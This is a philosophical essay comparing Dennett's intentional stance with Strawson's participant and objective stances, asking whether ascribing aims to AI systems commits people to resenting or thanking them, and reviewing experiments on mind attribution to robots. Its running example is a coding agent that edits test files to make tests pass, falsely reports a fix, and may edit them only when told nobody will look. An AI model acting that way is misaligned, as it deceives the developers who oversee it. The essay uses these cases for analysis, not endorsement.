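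Strawson never claimed that ascribing beliefs and desires to someone is enough to engage with them. He discusses people whose behaviour we can understand only through their unconscious purposes, and a psychoanalyst who suspends ordinary moral reactions toward a patient in order to help. The analyst is detached but still takes the intentional stance by ascribing purposes to the patient. Dennett begins his paper with a similar case, in which an analyst explains a man's inability to say the word "father" by the man's unconscious hatred and his beliefs about his father. Dennett's complaint about merging two choices therefore applies much better to MacKay than to Strawson.

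### Whether the personal stance is the participant stance

Matching the participant stance with the personal stance, and the objective stance with the other three, is nearly right, but "moral commitment" can mean two things. It can mean what we owe someone, as in MacKay's remark about not dismantling Joe, or what we demand of others, which Strawson's reactive attitudes depend on.

Mason points out that people can wrong someone with a severe mental illness even if it makes no sense to resent anything she does. She still has rights, though someone else may have to assert them for her, and her wishes should count in decisions about her, sometimes decisively. So taking the objective stance toward a person doesn't mean treating her as a thing. Likewise, an owner owes his dog food and shelter whether or not he could reasonably resent it for chewing his shoes.

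Dennett seems to have thought of the personal stance as mutual. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he describes a theme in the literature that anything we take the personal stance toward must be able to reciprocate in some way. That requirement brings the personal stance close to Strawson's participant stance. Without it, someone could take the personal stance toward an AI system by refusing to mistreat it while demanding nothing in return.

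Dennett and Strawson also disagree about how far we choose our stance. In 1973 Dennett called moral commitment a choice that depends on one's ends and desires and can't be proved right or wrong. Strawson thought nobody chooses the participant stance as a whole, because it comes with human society, but that within it we can ask whether there are good grounds for exempting a particular agent. If a man decides to treat his chatbot as a person, then on Dennett's 1973 view we can't prove him wrong, though we can ask what his decision is for. A Strawsonian can ask whether the chatbot is capable of the relationship he wants with it.

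### Detachment with feeling

Dennett also objected to how Strawson described the tension between the participant and objective stances. Strawson said one is tempted to call it a tension "between our humanity and our intelligence". Dennett read this as a cautious proposal that aligned the mechanistic stances with cold rationality and the intentional stance with emotion. He replied that a chess player can work out an opponent's plans without any emotion, while a car owner can be very sentimental about a machine.

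Both examples are convincing, but Strawson says in his next sentence that this description would distort both humanity and intelligence. He also says the objective stance can include a good deal of emotion, even repulsion, and excludes only the reactive attitudes and the kind of love two adults can feel for each other. And he counts reasoning with people as part of engagement, which would be surprising if he thought engagement was the emotional option.

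A footnote further supports Dennett's complaint. In it, Strawson accepts that one might say we would be nearer to purely rational creatures the more the objective attitude dominated our relations with others. He adds that, even if we had the choice, it would not necessarily be rational to become more purely rational. He thus connects detachment with a kind of rationality in the person who takes the stance. The intentional stance assumes rationality in the system being predicted, and Strawson does not deny in the footnote that a detached observer can make that assumption.

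A person can feel affection for a thing without engaging with it, as a doting car owner does. He may polish the car every Sunday and grieve when it is scrapped, but he doesn't seriously think it is obliged to start for him on cold mornings, and if he swears at it, he is only pretending to quarrel.

Parents can be detached in this sense even while thinking about what a child meant. Beglin imagines parents who learn that their young child has hurt another child at daycare. They may care deeply about how she regards other children and feel worried for her, or doubtful about how they are raising her, without resenting her. They ascribe a motive to her and respond to it as the people bringing her up.

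Hatred is harder to classify as participant or objective. Watson recalls watching a television documentary about an American Nazi, whom he loathed and would gladly have seen dead. He calls his attitude participant and reactive, yet he did not see the man as someone with whom he could have a moral conversation. Mason counts contempt as reactive when the person who feels it demands that its target recognise what he has done. When that person has given up on the target, she counts the contempt as a form of the objective stance in which the feeling is aversion. By that test, Watson's loathing could be objective if he made no such demand. Watson himself saw a conflict between the idea that responsibility requires some openness to moral criticism and the idea that the most evil conduct deserves blame above all.

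### The objective stance as a refuge

The objective stance can be *fitting* toward small children and people with severe mental illness, meaning that they really have the features that someone taking the stance sees in them. In Mason's account, the relevant feature is an inability to respond to *normative expectations*, the demands we hold people to and that still apply when people breach them. Someone who takes the stance toward an ordinary adult as a refuge from what Strawson called "the strains of involvement" can't justify it by that inability.

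Mason studies this refuge through Camille and Paul, the married couple in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le Mépris*. Camille comes to believe that Paul has tried to trade her sexual favours for professional advancement. At first her contempt is reactive. She avoids him and refuses to explain why, because she wants him to see for himself what he has done. Mason then imagines a crueller Paul, who lashes out whenever anyone questions his motives. Camille can't bear to stay vulnerable to him but isn't ready to leave, so she tries to stop caring in this reactive way about how he treats her.

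If Camille succeeds, Paul can still disappoint or sadden her, but she no longer holds him to the demands that would make his behaviour a wrong against her. She stops quarrelling with him and, when she needs something, appeals to whatever incentives might move him. Mason says that Camille has refused him "authorial power", the power to give his actions a personal meaning for her. Mason compares exercising this power to convincing someone, which also requires the other person's cooperation. Paul escapes Camille's contempt, but he is no longer one of the people whose conduct toward her she takes personally.

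Strawson thought that nobody can take refuge in the objective stance for long, so someone for whom the strain of involvement stays too great has to do something else, such as end the relationship. On Mason's account, a marriage cannot survive this refuge because lovers are open to being hurt and pleased by what each other's actions mean, and the refuge works only by removing that openness. Kindness can also be a strain. Someone whose friend is always doing him favours may come to feel indebted and withdraw to escape the burden of gratitude.

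Camille can keep predicting what Paul will do from what he wants and believes. She has moved from the participant stance to the objective stance but still takes the intentional stance toward him.

### Combining the stances

The three predictive stances and two relational ones give six combinations. The table shows a human or animal case and an AI case for each.

| | Objective stance | Participant stance |
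|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | Human: a surgeon treats a patient's epileptic seizures. AI: a technician expects a chatbot to go offline because its servers are overheating. | Empty on its own. Human: a woman predicts from the wine that her husband will fall asleep at dinner, but resents his decision to drink it. AI: a user curses a chatbot during a power cut. |
| Design stance | Human: an asylum attendant manages a patient's fixed responses. AI: a developer rewords a request to avoid a known quirk. | Empty on its own. Human: a man predicts from habit that his hungry brother will snap at him, but resents only what he thinks his brother meant. AI: a customer thanks a scripted message. |
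| Intentional stance | Human or animal: a negotiator bargains with a hostage-taker, or a hunter stalks a tiger. AI: a tester probes a chatbot's aims. | Human: two friends quarrel over a broken promise. AI: a developer feels cheated by a coding agent. |

The physical stance combines easily with detachment, though we seldom know enough physiology to predict a person's behaviour this way. Dennett mentions surgery for epilepsy as one of the few exceptions.

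Dennett's example for the design stance is an asylum attendant who manipulates an "obsessively counter-suggestive patient". If the patient always does the opposite of what he is told, the attendant can get him to lunch by telling him to stay in his room. The trick keeps working because the pattern is fixed. A patient who merely wanted to be difficult would soon see through it, and the attendant would have to start thinking about his plans. Dennett also describes a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, then inspects the burrow before taking the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. An observer can predict the next inspection from the routine, without asking whether it makes sense. The developer does something similar if she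 finds that mentioning the test file makes her agent more likely to edit it, and so leaves it out of her request. The doting car owner also takes the design stance, though with more affection.

Nobody can take the participant stance using the physical or design stance alone. Resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of someone's will, which we can judge only by supposing that he knew or wanted something. This is why Dennett calls the intentional stance a precondition of any moral stance. A woman at dinner can predict how the wine will affect her husband's sleep from the alcohol alone, but to resent him she has to think that he knew what it would do and drank it anyway. A full physical explanation of his drinking would not show that he had no reasons for it. Dennett observes that when a calculator gives 108 as the product of 18 and 6, the answer is correct even though its circuits may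 have forced it to give that answer.

In the AI cases, there may be no such further description. A user who curses a chatbot during a power cut has no one's will to react to, unless he blames the electricity company. A customer who thanks a scripted message may be polite out of habit, or grateful to whoever wrote it.

The intentional stance is easy to combine with detachment when the other party is a tiger or a stranger whom one deals with professionally. With a spouse, the combination lasts only while one is taking refuge from the strains of involvement. A chess player can move from detachment to engagement within a single game. She works out her opponent's plans with complete detachment until she discovers that he moved a piece while she was away from the board. She then becomes indignant, though she still predicts him in the same way. Parents make the change more gradually. Strawson describes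 their treatment of a young child as a compromise between detachment and engagement that keeps shifting toward full engagement as the child grows up.

The chatbot's tester is the AI counterpart of the negotiator. She might give the chatbot a task that would be easier if it read a file she has told it not to open. If it reads the file, she changes the task to find out whether it was trying to get the answer or opens every file it can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conversational systems as a particularly clear example of what invites the intentional stance, and adds that taking this stance assumes nothing about their real nature.

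The tester can talk to the chatbot and still take the objective stance toward it. Dennett treats communication as one kind of interaction within the intentional stance, and Strawson accepts that we can talk to someone we view with detachment. She may even type an angry complaint to see whether the chatbot changes its story, but she is only pretending to quarrel. If it lies to her, she records the lie as a test result and doesn't resent it.

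The developer who feels cheated has moved into the participant stance, at least for the moment, but her feeling does not show that the agent has a will whose quality she could resent. She may also find it easier to step back than Camille did. Strawson thought that sustained detachment from other people would bring unbearable human isolation, but the developer can stay detached from a coding agent for years without giving up any human relationships.

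## Whether ascribing beliefs and desires to an AI commits one to resentment and gratitude

Suppose the developer now predicts her coding agent's behaviour entirely from its aims. She says that it wants the tests to pass and believes that editing them is the quickest way, and she means this as seriously as she would if she were describing a colleague. When the agent alters another test, she restores the file, makes a note and feels nothing toward it. She would be making a mistake if ascribing beliefs and desires to something committed one to resenting its bad behaviour, but Dennett thought it did not.

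### The hunter and the robot

Dennett argues, against MacKay and Strawson, that choosing to predict a system from its beliefs and desires differs from committing oneself to it morally.

Ascribing beliefs and desires to a system does not morally commit one to it without another premise. The tiger hunter is a counterexample to the view that any creature clever enough to call for the intentional stance has claims on whoever takes it. Dennett grants that we feel some pull to disapprove of hunting so wily an animal, but the hunter can consistently believe that the tiger wants to reach the river unnoticed and that he may shoot it.

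MacKay could reply that a tiger cannot take part in the kind of exchange that gives Joe his claims on us. But Dennett's robot has had long conversations with its owner, so it can take part in that kind of exchange, and Dennett still sees nothing monstrous in taking it apart.

Many people do think it wrong to shoot tigers, and they might think it wrong to dismantle a robot that could suffer. But these acts would be wrong because of the suffering. The tiger would suffer just as much if the hunter had found it by following its tracks and never thought about its beliefs.

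Both examples concern what someone may do to a system, whereas resentment concerns what he may hold against it. Suppose the tiger circles back and kills the hunter's dog, as he feared it would. He may grieve for the dog, and the next day he will still ask what the tiger wants and knows. He makes no error of reasoning if he holds nothing against the tiger, and neither does the developer if she restores her file and holds nothing against the system.

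Dennett concludes that the intentional stance is a precondition of any moral stance but is not itself a moral stance. His examples show that ascribing beliefs and desires does not always bring moral commitment. Ascribing certain beliefs and desires might still do so, as might some other feature of the intentional stance. At least four arguments support one or the other of these possibilities.

### Aims that show disregard

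1. The developer predicts the agent by supposing that it wants the tests to pass and knows that the new figures are wrong.
2. Anything that knowingly gives her wrong figures to get what it wants shows disregard for her.
3. Resentment is the response to disregard.
4. So in making her prediction, the developer ascribes to the agent exactly what people resent.

The argument has some force because resentment often depends little on the size of the damage. Strawson notes that the injury in deliberate rudeness or an insult lies mainly in the attitude. The developer might correct the invoices in an afternoon and still mind that the agent told her the function was fixed.

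The problem is that "disregard" in the second premise can mean two things. It can mean taking no account of someone, as a chess computer takes no account of your hopes when it captures your queen, or it can mean withholding regard that the person is entitled to demand. Resentment, as Strawson describes it, responds to the second kind. Ascribing aims to the agent can show that it took no account of the developer, but predicting its behavior well does not settle whether she is entitled to demand regard from it.

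The ascription may also include too little to support the argument. "It wants the tests to pass and believes that editing them is the quickest way" doesn't mention the developer. To find out whether it should, she could run the same job twice, telling the agent once that she will read every changed line and once that nobody will. If it edits the tests both times, its view of her seems to make no difference. If it edits them only when told nobody will look, she will predict its behavior better by supposing that it knows she objects and wants to avoid notice. That is much closer to what people resent in a dishonest contractor. But a similar description fits a fox that raids the henhouse only when the farmer is out, and the farmer doesn't resent the fox.

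*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a stronger reply. It accepts that ascribing beliefs and desires to a language model helps people predict what it will do, but denies that this establishes agency. It argues that language models do not recognise reasons as reasons or endorse their outputs as commitments, so a model can produce a good argument for honesty without treating honesty as binding. If that is right, a model is incapable of the kind of disregard that matters for resentment. But the reply relies on a distinction between intrinsic and merely ascribed intentionality, which is hard to reconcile with Dennett's view that a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts it well enough. The fox example doesn't need this distinction, because the farmer has no grievance against the fox even if its beliefs are as real as his own.

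A thought experiment of Dennett's, which Stich recounts, suggests another reason why ascribing beliefs and desires does not settle whether to feel resentment. Dennett imagines two robots that behave like a woman named Mary. Ruth has internal processes that closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different computational strategy. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three will do. Someone who thinks contempt depends partly on what goes on inside a person could resent Mary and suspend judgment about Sally without changing any of these ascriptions, while someone who thinks contempt is only a pattern in behaviour will treat them alike. Both responses rely on a view about what contempt is, which the intentional stance does not supply.

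The argument is even weaker for gratitude. Suppose the agent repairs the function properly and also discovers that some customers have overpaid. If the developer predicts the agent best by supposing that it wants to complete whatever task it receives, her benefit is a side effect of an aim other than helping her, and Strawson thought such a benefit was no ground for gratitude. She can be very glad of the result, but the aim she has ascribed to the agent gives her no reason to thank it.

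### Rationality as a norm

1. To take the intentional stance is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, and to predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.
2. So whoever takes the stance measures the system against a norm.
3. To measure someone against a norm is to hold them to it.
4. Whoever holds someone to a norm is open to resenting a breach.
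5. So whoever takes the intentional stance is open to resentment.

Dennett accepts that rationality is a normative idea. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, also finds the intentional stance partly normative because of rationality's role in it. He adds that in ordinary life it seems natural to ascribe personhood, openly or tacitly, to whatever we interpret this way. Stich wanted to remove idealised rationality from Dennett's account, which would undercut the first premise, but the argument fails even if idealised rationality stays.

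The third premise is false. Strawson wrote that "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", where the demand is moral and the attitudes are resentment and indignation. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's theory, described this in 1994 as "holding a person to an expectation (or demand)". On his account, holding someone to an expectation means being susceptible to reactive attitudes if they breach it.

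Macnamara, in *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, illustrates this attitude with an example of someone who gives it up. Your partner forgets your birthday every year, and for the first few years you resent it. Then you decide that she is lovely in every other respect and that you would rather avoid the annual quarrel. You still believe she ought to remember, but you no longer hold her to it.

If someone can believe that a partner ought to do better without holding her to it, they can do the same even more easily with a norm of rationality. A chess computer that lets you take its queen for nothing has done something it ought not to have done, but you are delighted. You resent a blackmailer who makes his threat at the perfect moment, even though his reasoning may have been flawless. Likewise, if the coding agent wanted passing tests and edited the test file to get them, it met the norm of rationality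 but not the norm of honest work. The developer can predict what it will do without the norm of honest work.

The argument is appealing partly because the word "expect" is ambiguous. "I expect the train at five past eight" usually states a *predictive expectation*, a belief about what will happen that the speaker revises if it proves wrong. "I expect you to tell me the truth" usually states a *normative expectation*, which still stands after someone has lied. If the agent has altered tests in three of its last five jobs, the developer might put the chance that it will do so next time at about 60%, and she should lower that figure if it leaves the tests alone in the next five. The rule against altering tests applies in full whatever her estimate. She could hold a human colleague to the same rule while being almost certain that he will break it.

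People also respond to a surprise differently depending on which kind of expectation has failed. Dennett observes that when someone does something we did not predict, we first look for an outside explanation, such as that he did not hear us or does not know English, and question his rationality only later. These explanations sound like Strawson's excuses. "He didn't know" can let a predictor keep assuming that the man is rational, and it can also give someone he has hurt a reason not to resent him. If the developer finds that her instruction to leave the tests alone never reached the agent, she will revise her forecast of what it does when it has the instruction, but she has nothing to forgive unless she was also holding the agent to the rule.

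Shanahan says nobody would ask a watch to get it right next time, but people do ask this of coding agents. A developer may say it to make good work more likely, and will try other words if the request fails. A developer may instead mean it as a demand, and will feel let down if it fails.

Macnamara thinks Wallace ties resentment too closely to demands. In one of her examples, you have a paper due in twenty hours and ask your roommate, who is about to go to campus, to return three library books for you. She refuses merely because she doesn't feel like it. She probably had no obligation to help, yet your resentment seems apt. Macnamara concludes that people can resent conduct that is morally bad without being strictly wrong. But this does not rescue the argument, because the roommate was not being irrational either. You resent how little she cares about you, and the standard she falls short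 of does not depend on assuming that she is rational.

In human relationships the two kinds of expectation often occur together. In *Responsibility*, Björnsson discusses the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's suggestion that our practices of responsibility also involve predicting that people will do good things nobody requires of them. You might expect your neighbour to help you move house because he is kind, and be grateful when he does. If he is too ill to come, your prediction was wrong, but he has not let you down.

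### Conversation and trust

1. People deal with AI systems largely by talking to them.
2. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker intends to produce some response in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this, and intends the hearer to respond because of that recognition.
3. Speakers cannot regularly succeed in this without trust.
4. Someone who trusts another is open to betrayal, and so to resentment.
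5. So anyone who talks to an AI system is open to resenting it.

Dennett accepts Grice's analysis and agrees that communication would be impossible in a community without trust. He thinks this helps explain why people confuse the systems they can talk to with the members of their moral community. But he draws only the practical conclusion that establishing your trustworthiness in the eyes of someone who can communicate, "by hook or by crook", is a very effective way to influence him. A confidence trickster, for example, needs his victim to trust him but doesn't need to trust the victim.

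Dennett also denies that taking the intentional stance requires communication. If you throw rocks at a man or a tiger to make him leave, you rely on his having enough sense to go, but you are barely communicating with him, if at all. The developer can likewise influence her agent without telling it anything, by making the test file read-only.

However, his practical conclusion applies to a speaker who wants to influence a hearer, and the developer is often the hearer. When the agent reports that all the tests pass, she has to decide whether to believe it. She needs only predictive expectations to do this, because she can treat the report as evidence, as a driver treats a fuel gauge. Suppose she has checked a hundred such reports and found ninety true. She might then release minor changes on the strength of a report but check the invoices by hand. When a report turns out false, she lowers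 her estimate of how reliable the next one will be.

She could also take the agent's word for it, as people often do with colleagues. If a colleague says he has run the tests, she may not check, because checking would suggest she doubts his honesty. Björnsson describes Calhoun's idea of a basic trust that others will meet at least the most basic normative expectations. A colleague who lies abuses this trust as well as giving her false information. If the developer trusts her agent in the same way, she has already taken the participant stance and may well resent a false report. But she can ascribe the same beliefs and desires to the agent whether she trusts it or checks everything it does. The argument therefore applies to people who trust an AI system in this way, but not to everyone who talks to one.

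It is also disputed whether Grice's analysis fits a language model's replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that some authors argue such models lack communicative intentions. Someone taking the intentional stance can still ascribe these intentions if doing so helps predict the model's next reply. That gives her no reason to trust the model as she would trust a colleague, since she would also ascribe communicative intentions to a known liar.

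### A response that is hard to resist

1. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system that talks can hardly help treating it as a person.
2. To treat something as a person includes being ready to resent it and thank it.
3. If one thing you do makes another practically unavoidable, then doing it commits you to the other.
4. So taking the intentional stance toward a system that talks commits you to resentment and gratitude.

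Dennett had already conceded much of the first premise in 1973, and fifty years later he was seriously worried about our inclination to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Schliesser discusses, he called this inclination "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" and warned that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. He pointed out that societies have always punished counterfeiters of money severely, because they undermine the trust on which society depends.

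In that sentence Dennett equates treating something as a person with adopting the intentional stance, and so merges the two choices he had separated in 1973. But his argument depends on keeping them separate, because a counterfeit person, like a counterfeit banknote, is not the real thing, even though one can talk to it and predict it like a person. Schliesser more carefully says that all persons are intentional systems, but that successfully treating something as an intentional system does not make it a person.

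The third premise confuses a cause with a commitment. A passenger may be unable to take a bumpy flight without fear, but taking the flight doesn't commit her to thinking that the plane will crash. Similarly, a user may feel hurt all evening by a chatbot's insult while believing that nobody meant it. Fenoglio thinks emotional projection of this kind belongs entirely to the receiver. In his view, emotional wording in a conversation only changes which continuations the model makes probable. Even if he is wrong about the model, the user's hurt feelings don't show that ascribing beliefs and desires to it commits her to resenting it.

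The first premise is also too general. Schliesser points out that people have regularly treated other people and animals as things, even though both are intentional systems. He thinks Dennett should have warned more specifically about systems that companies design to make us automatically treat them as persons. Designers can exploit our tendency to see an agent behind even rudimentary eyes that seem to follow us. If so, how strongly people are inclined to treat a system as a person depends on details of the product. The developer may find it harder to stay detached if her agent writes "I'm so sorry, I let you down" than if it prints "2 test files changed", even when the same model has made the same edit.

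The pull also does not always prevent detachment. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, use Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance to explain how people can treat social robots as mere designed artefacts and yet be willing to interact with them as if they were real agents. The developer might likewise say "it's cheating again" while looking for the setting that causes the behaviour.

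People can also feel drawn toward attitudes such as resentment when they argue about systems they have never talked to. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) reports that researchers' discussions of bias in AI became surprisingly heated. It conjectures that people treat these systems as ersatz moral agents, perhaps because the systems can sentence criminals or select job applicants. By contrast, nobody calls a rice cooker a person because it uses AI techniques to steam rice. But some of the researchers may simply have been angry with the people who build or use biased systems. Experiments can show more directly how readily people blame an AI system itself.

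Dennett wanted strict liability laws for those who make counterfeit people, so that nobody would have to prove negligence or evil intent. This response to the danger does not require anyone to resent a chatbot. If such a law covered the coding agent, the developer could claim damages from its maker while remaining detached from the agent.

### Three senses of "optional"

One can agree with Dennett that the moral step is optional and still disagree with him about much else, because "optional" has three senses.

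Resentment is *logically optional* if someone can withhold it without contradicting anything else she believes. The developer can ascribe any aims she likes to the agent and consistently decline to resent it. Resentment of people is optional in the same sense, since you can believe your partner ought to have remembered your birthday and decide to let it go.

Resentment is *psychologically optional* if someone can avoid feeling it. Whether they can varies with the person, the occasion and the product. The developer may be calm about an edit she finds on Monday morning but furious about the same edit late on Friday, just before a release.

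In terms of fittingness, resentment is optional only if the facts don't settle whether it fits. In Macnamara's example, fear of the ice on a lake is fitting if the ice is dangerous. Resentment is fitting if the other party really did show the disregard it is resented for. Fear of thin ice is still fitting even if a skater is too brave to feel it.

You don't have to feel an emotion just because it is fitting, but whether it is fitting is not up to you. Resentment of the forgetful partner might be fitting, and you still make no mistake by giving it up for the sake of the relationship. Likewise, the developer may have good reasons to stay calm even if resentment of the agent would be fitting. If it would not be, she cannot change that by deciding to be angry.

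### Whether either step is a choice

Dennett called both moral commitment and predicting something from its aims choices that are "not provably right or wrong". He can hardly have meant that the choice to predict from aims is beyond criticism, since he says in the same paper that treating the West Wind as a cunning opponent is unlikely to improve anyone's weather forecasts. It is therefore a bad stance for someone who wants good forecasts. The developer is free to predict the agent from its aims, but if her predictions keep failing, she ought to try something else.

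Strawson holds that the participant stance as a whole is part of human nature, and that giving it up would require "what we cannot have, viz. a choice in this matter". Russell (2013) notes in *Responsibility, Naturalism, and "The Morality System"* that even those who follow Strawson's general strategy accept that his strong naturalism needs substantial modification, if not rejection. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that people have no choice about whether to give up the stance.

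In any case, the claim concerns people's attitudes toward one another, and they have more choice about their attitudes toward AI systems. A company can decide whether to give its coding agent a name and an apologetic manner, and whether its staff should thank the agent or just read its logs. Strawson thought that if we could choose our reactive attitudes, we could do so rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. If a company found that engineers who get angry with the agent check its work more carefully, it would have a reason to tolerate the anger, or even encourage it.

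A practical reason to feel anger or gratitude is not a reason to think that the feeling fits. If the agent's vendor paid users to feel grateful to it, they would have a reason to try, but the payment would not be evidence that the agent had shown them any goodwill. Resentment and gratitude both present someone as having shown a certain quality of will, and that can be false. Dennett's phrase "not provably right or wrong" is therefore doubtful as a description of these attitudes, unless he meant only that nobody can strictly prove what quality of will anyone has shown. It is more plausible for other kinds of moral commitment. A man who promises himself never to delete his old chatbot has made a decision about his own conduct and need not have misdescribed the chatbot.

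A defender of Dennett could reply that human practice determines what counts as disregard, and that people can change their practices. Perhaps people will come to hold AI agents to promises and accept their apologies. But a single user can't make that change alone, just as a chess player can't decide mid-game that her bishop moves like a rook, even though people invented the rules and could change them. So the developer can be wrong about whether her agent has shown her the sort of disregard that people now resent.

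### Whether resentment presupposes the intentional stance

If the intentional stance is a precondition of any moral stance, nobody can resent or thank a system without ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Puttergill (1997) defends a similar claim in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*. He argues that we hold people responsible only for actions, and that a bodily movement is an action only if the person's beliefs and desires explain it.

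In Puttergill's example, a woman named Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. If an epileptic seizure made her drop it, she was no more an agent than the wind would have been. If she broke it out of spite, because she coveted it but knew she could never own it and didn't want anyone else to enjoy it, we can blame her. The belief or desire must also be part of the person's reason for the behaviour, not just its cause. Puttergill imagines freezing because he believes that a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The belief causes him to freeze but does not make freezing reasonable. If he shouts a warning instead, the same belief is part of his reason for shouting. The pedestrian can thank him for the shout, but it would be strange to resent him for freezing.

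We take the intentional stance even when we resent people whose behaviour we can't predict, because Dennett's stance covers explanation as well as prediction. Everyone in an office may resent a manager even though nobody can predict what will enrage him next. They resent him for what he seemed to want and know when he shouted at someone, which they can judge afterwards.

The forgotten birthday is a harder case, because your partner neither wanted to hurt you nor noticed the day passing. You probably resent what her forgetting seems to show, which is that she remembers the things she cares about and your birthday is not among them. This is still a claim about her desires. If you learned that a head injury had destroyed her memory for dates, you would have much less reason to resent her.

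People sometimes ascribe beliefs and desires to someone only after recognising them as a person. Schliesser points out that when relatives ask what a comatose patient would wish, they take the intentional stance because they already recognise him as a person. A user might similarly decide that a chatbot is his friend and only then begin to ascribe wishes to it. Unlike the relatives, he may be wrong to think there is anyone whose wishes he could consider.

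Puttergill doubts, however, that Dennett's version of the intentional stance is enough for holding someone responsible. He thinks we hold people responsible from what he calls the *folk stance*, which requires that beliefs and desires play a causal role in what someone does. Dennett's stance requires only that ascribing them yields good predictions and explanations.

Suppose the developer discovers that her agent never chose to edit the tests. A faulty clean-up script replaced the two right answers whenever a job lasted more than ten minutes, and by coincidence the only jobs that ran that long were ones where the agent had failed to repair the code. The ascription "it wants the tests to pass" had correctly predicted every edit. She would immediately stop feeling cheated by the agent, which supports Puttergill. Dennett could answer that the ascription was never a good one, because it would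 have made a wrong prediction as soon as the agent failed at a short job or succeeded at a long one.

That answer can't be given for a system like Sally, whose actions fit Mary's beliefs and desires in every situation. On Dennett's account, this is enough for Sally to have those beliefs and desires, but Puttergill thinks we must still ask whether they cause her actions. If Puttergill is right, a developer who ascribes aims to her coding agent only to predict its behavior has not yet ascribed anything to it that she could resent.

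## What experiments show about ascribing minds to AI and blaming it

Many people at least sometimes explain what robots and chatbots do by citing beliefs and aims, and many assign an AI some blame for harm. It is less clear whether people who explain an AI's actions this way also tend to blame, resent or thank it. Researchers have meant different things by "blame". Some asked who caused the harm, some who was legally at fault and some who should be punished, but few of the experiments below asked whether participants felt angry.

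### Asking people to explain a robot

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced InStance, a widely used questionnaire for measuring the intentional stance. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub, with a slider between two explanations of its behaviour. In one item, iCub is playing cards and leans toward its opponent's cards while he is looking away, then returns to its place. Respondents move the slider toward one of two explanations, that iCub was trying to cheat or that it briefly lost its balance. Scores range from 0 (completely "mechanistic") to 100 (completely "mentalistic").

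The 106 Italian-speaking participants scored 40.73 on average, a slight lean toward mechanistic explanations. Their answers depended heavily on the scene, with averages for single items ranging from about 10 to 78. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 27 averaged above 50. Participants tended to move the slider well toward one end, which suggests that they were choosing between two kinds of explanation.

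Marchesi and colleagues also showed that the average was significantly above 0, but this is a weak test, since someone who moved the slider at random would average about 50. They describe the mechanistic explanations as belonging to the design stance, but some of these refer to malfunctions, such as a loss of balance, which on Dennett's account call for the physical stance. A low score therefore shows that someone avoided the intentional stance, but not whether they took the design stance or the physical stance.

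The questionnaire does not compare robots with people, because it would be odd to explain a person's behaviour by the calibration of their motors. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes two other surveys in which people rated robots' behaviour about as intentional as the same behaviour by humans. But these people were considering written scenarios or pictures, not reacting to a robot in the room. In a comparison that Marchesi and colleagues discuss, people explained both a person's and a robot's behaviour by mental causes but were less confident about the robot.

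*The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) describes a later version of the measure and two studies that tested its structure. Participants still judge mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions of a robot in three photographs. Neither version measures blame. Someone who thinks iCub tried to cheat would get the same score whether they were indignant, amused or indifferent.

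### Whether people expect a robot to be rational

Datteri (2026) objects in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that InStance and similar studies test only half of the intentional stance. Dennett's procedure begins by treating the system as a rational agent, but these studies measure only whether people ascribe mental states to it.

Datteri describes two observers watching a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Both say that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational given that belief and desire. The second has only noticed that the robot turns toward whichever room it believes the station is in. Both expect it to head for the kitchen, but their predictions can differ in other situations, because the second observer may have noticed regularities that are not rational. Datteri suggests that the second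 observer is taking a "mentalistic design stance", which combines beliefs and desires with a mechanical view of how they produce behaviour.

The same difference could arise with the coding agent. Two developers may agree that it wants the tests to pass. If someone locks the test file, one developer may expect the agent to find another way to make the tests pass, while the other expects it to keep trying to edit the file. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire that only offered "it wants the tests to pass."

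An experiment with infants suggests how to tell them apart. Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one group of 12-month-olds a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its goal, and another group a ball that took the same path with the obstacle out of its way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball still curved than when it went straight. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest route available. Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt this task for robots.

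He also doubts that the mechanistic answers avoid ascribing mental states. One such answer is that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements", but tracking a hand arguably requires an internal representation of where the hand is. So some people who chose mechanistic answers may still have ascribed mental states to iCub.

The objection limits what we can infer from these scores about people's predictions. It matters less for blame, because people resent foolish colleagues as well as clever ones.

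### Irony from an AI companion

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people think an AI means to be ironic. Participants read short dialogues in Mandarin. In one, someone says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had, but everyone read the same text. Participants later classified the replies that did not fit the context as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

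Both groups chose irony most often, but the AI group chose it 634 times, compared with 842 in the human group. The AI group classified 455 replies as misunderstandings, compared with 177 in the human group. In the statistical model, the odds that someone would call a reply ironic were about a fifth as high for the AI as for a human, although the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.63 times the odds for a human.

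The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while participants read. Ironic replies produced a larger response than literal ones between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the key word, a period earlier work had linked to reinterpreting a sentence. The difference was 0.62 microvolts for the human and 0.35 for the AI. An earlier response, between 150 and 300 milliseconds, showed a similar pattern, with differences of 0.50 and 0.21 microvolts respectively.

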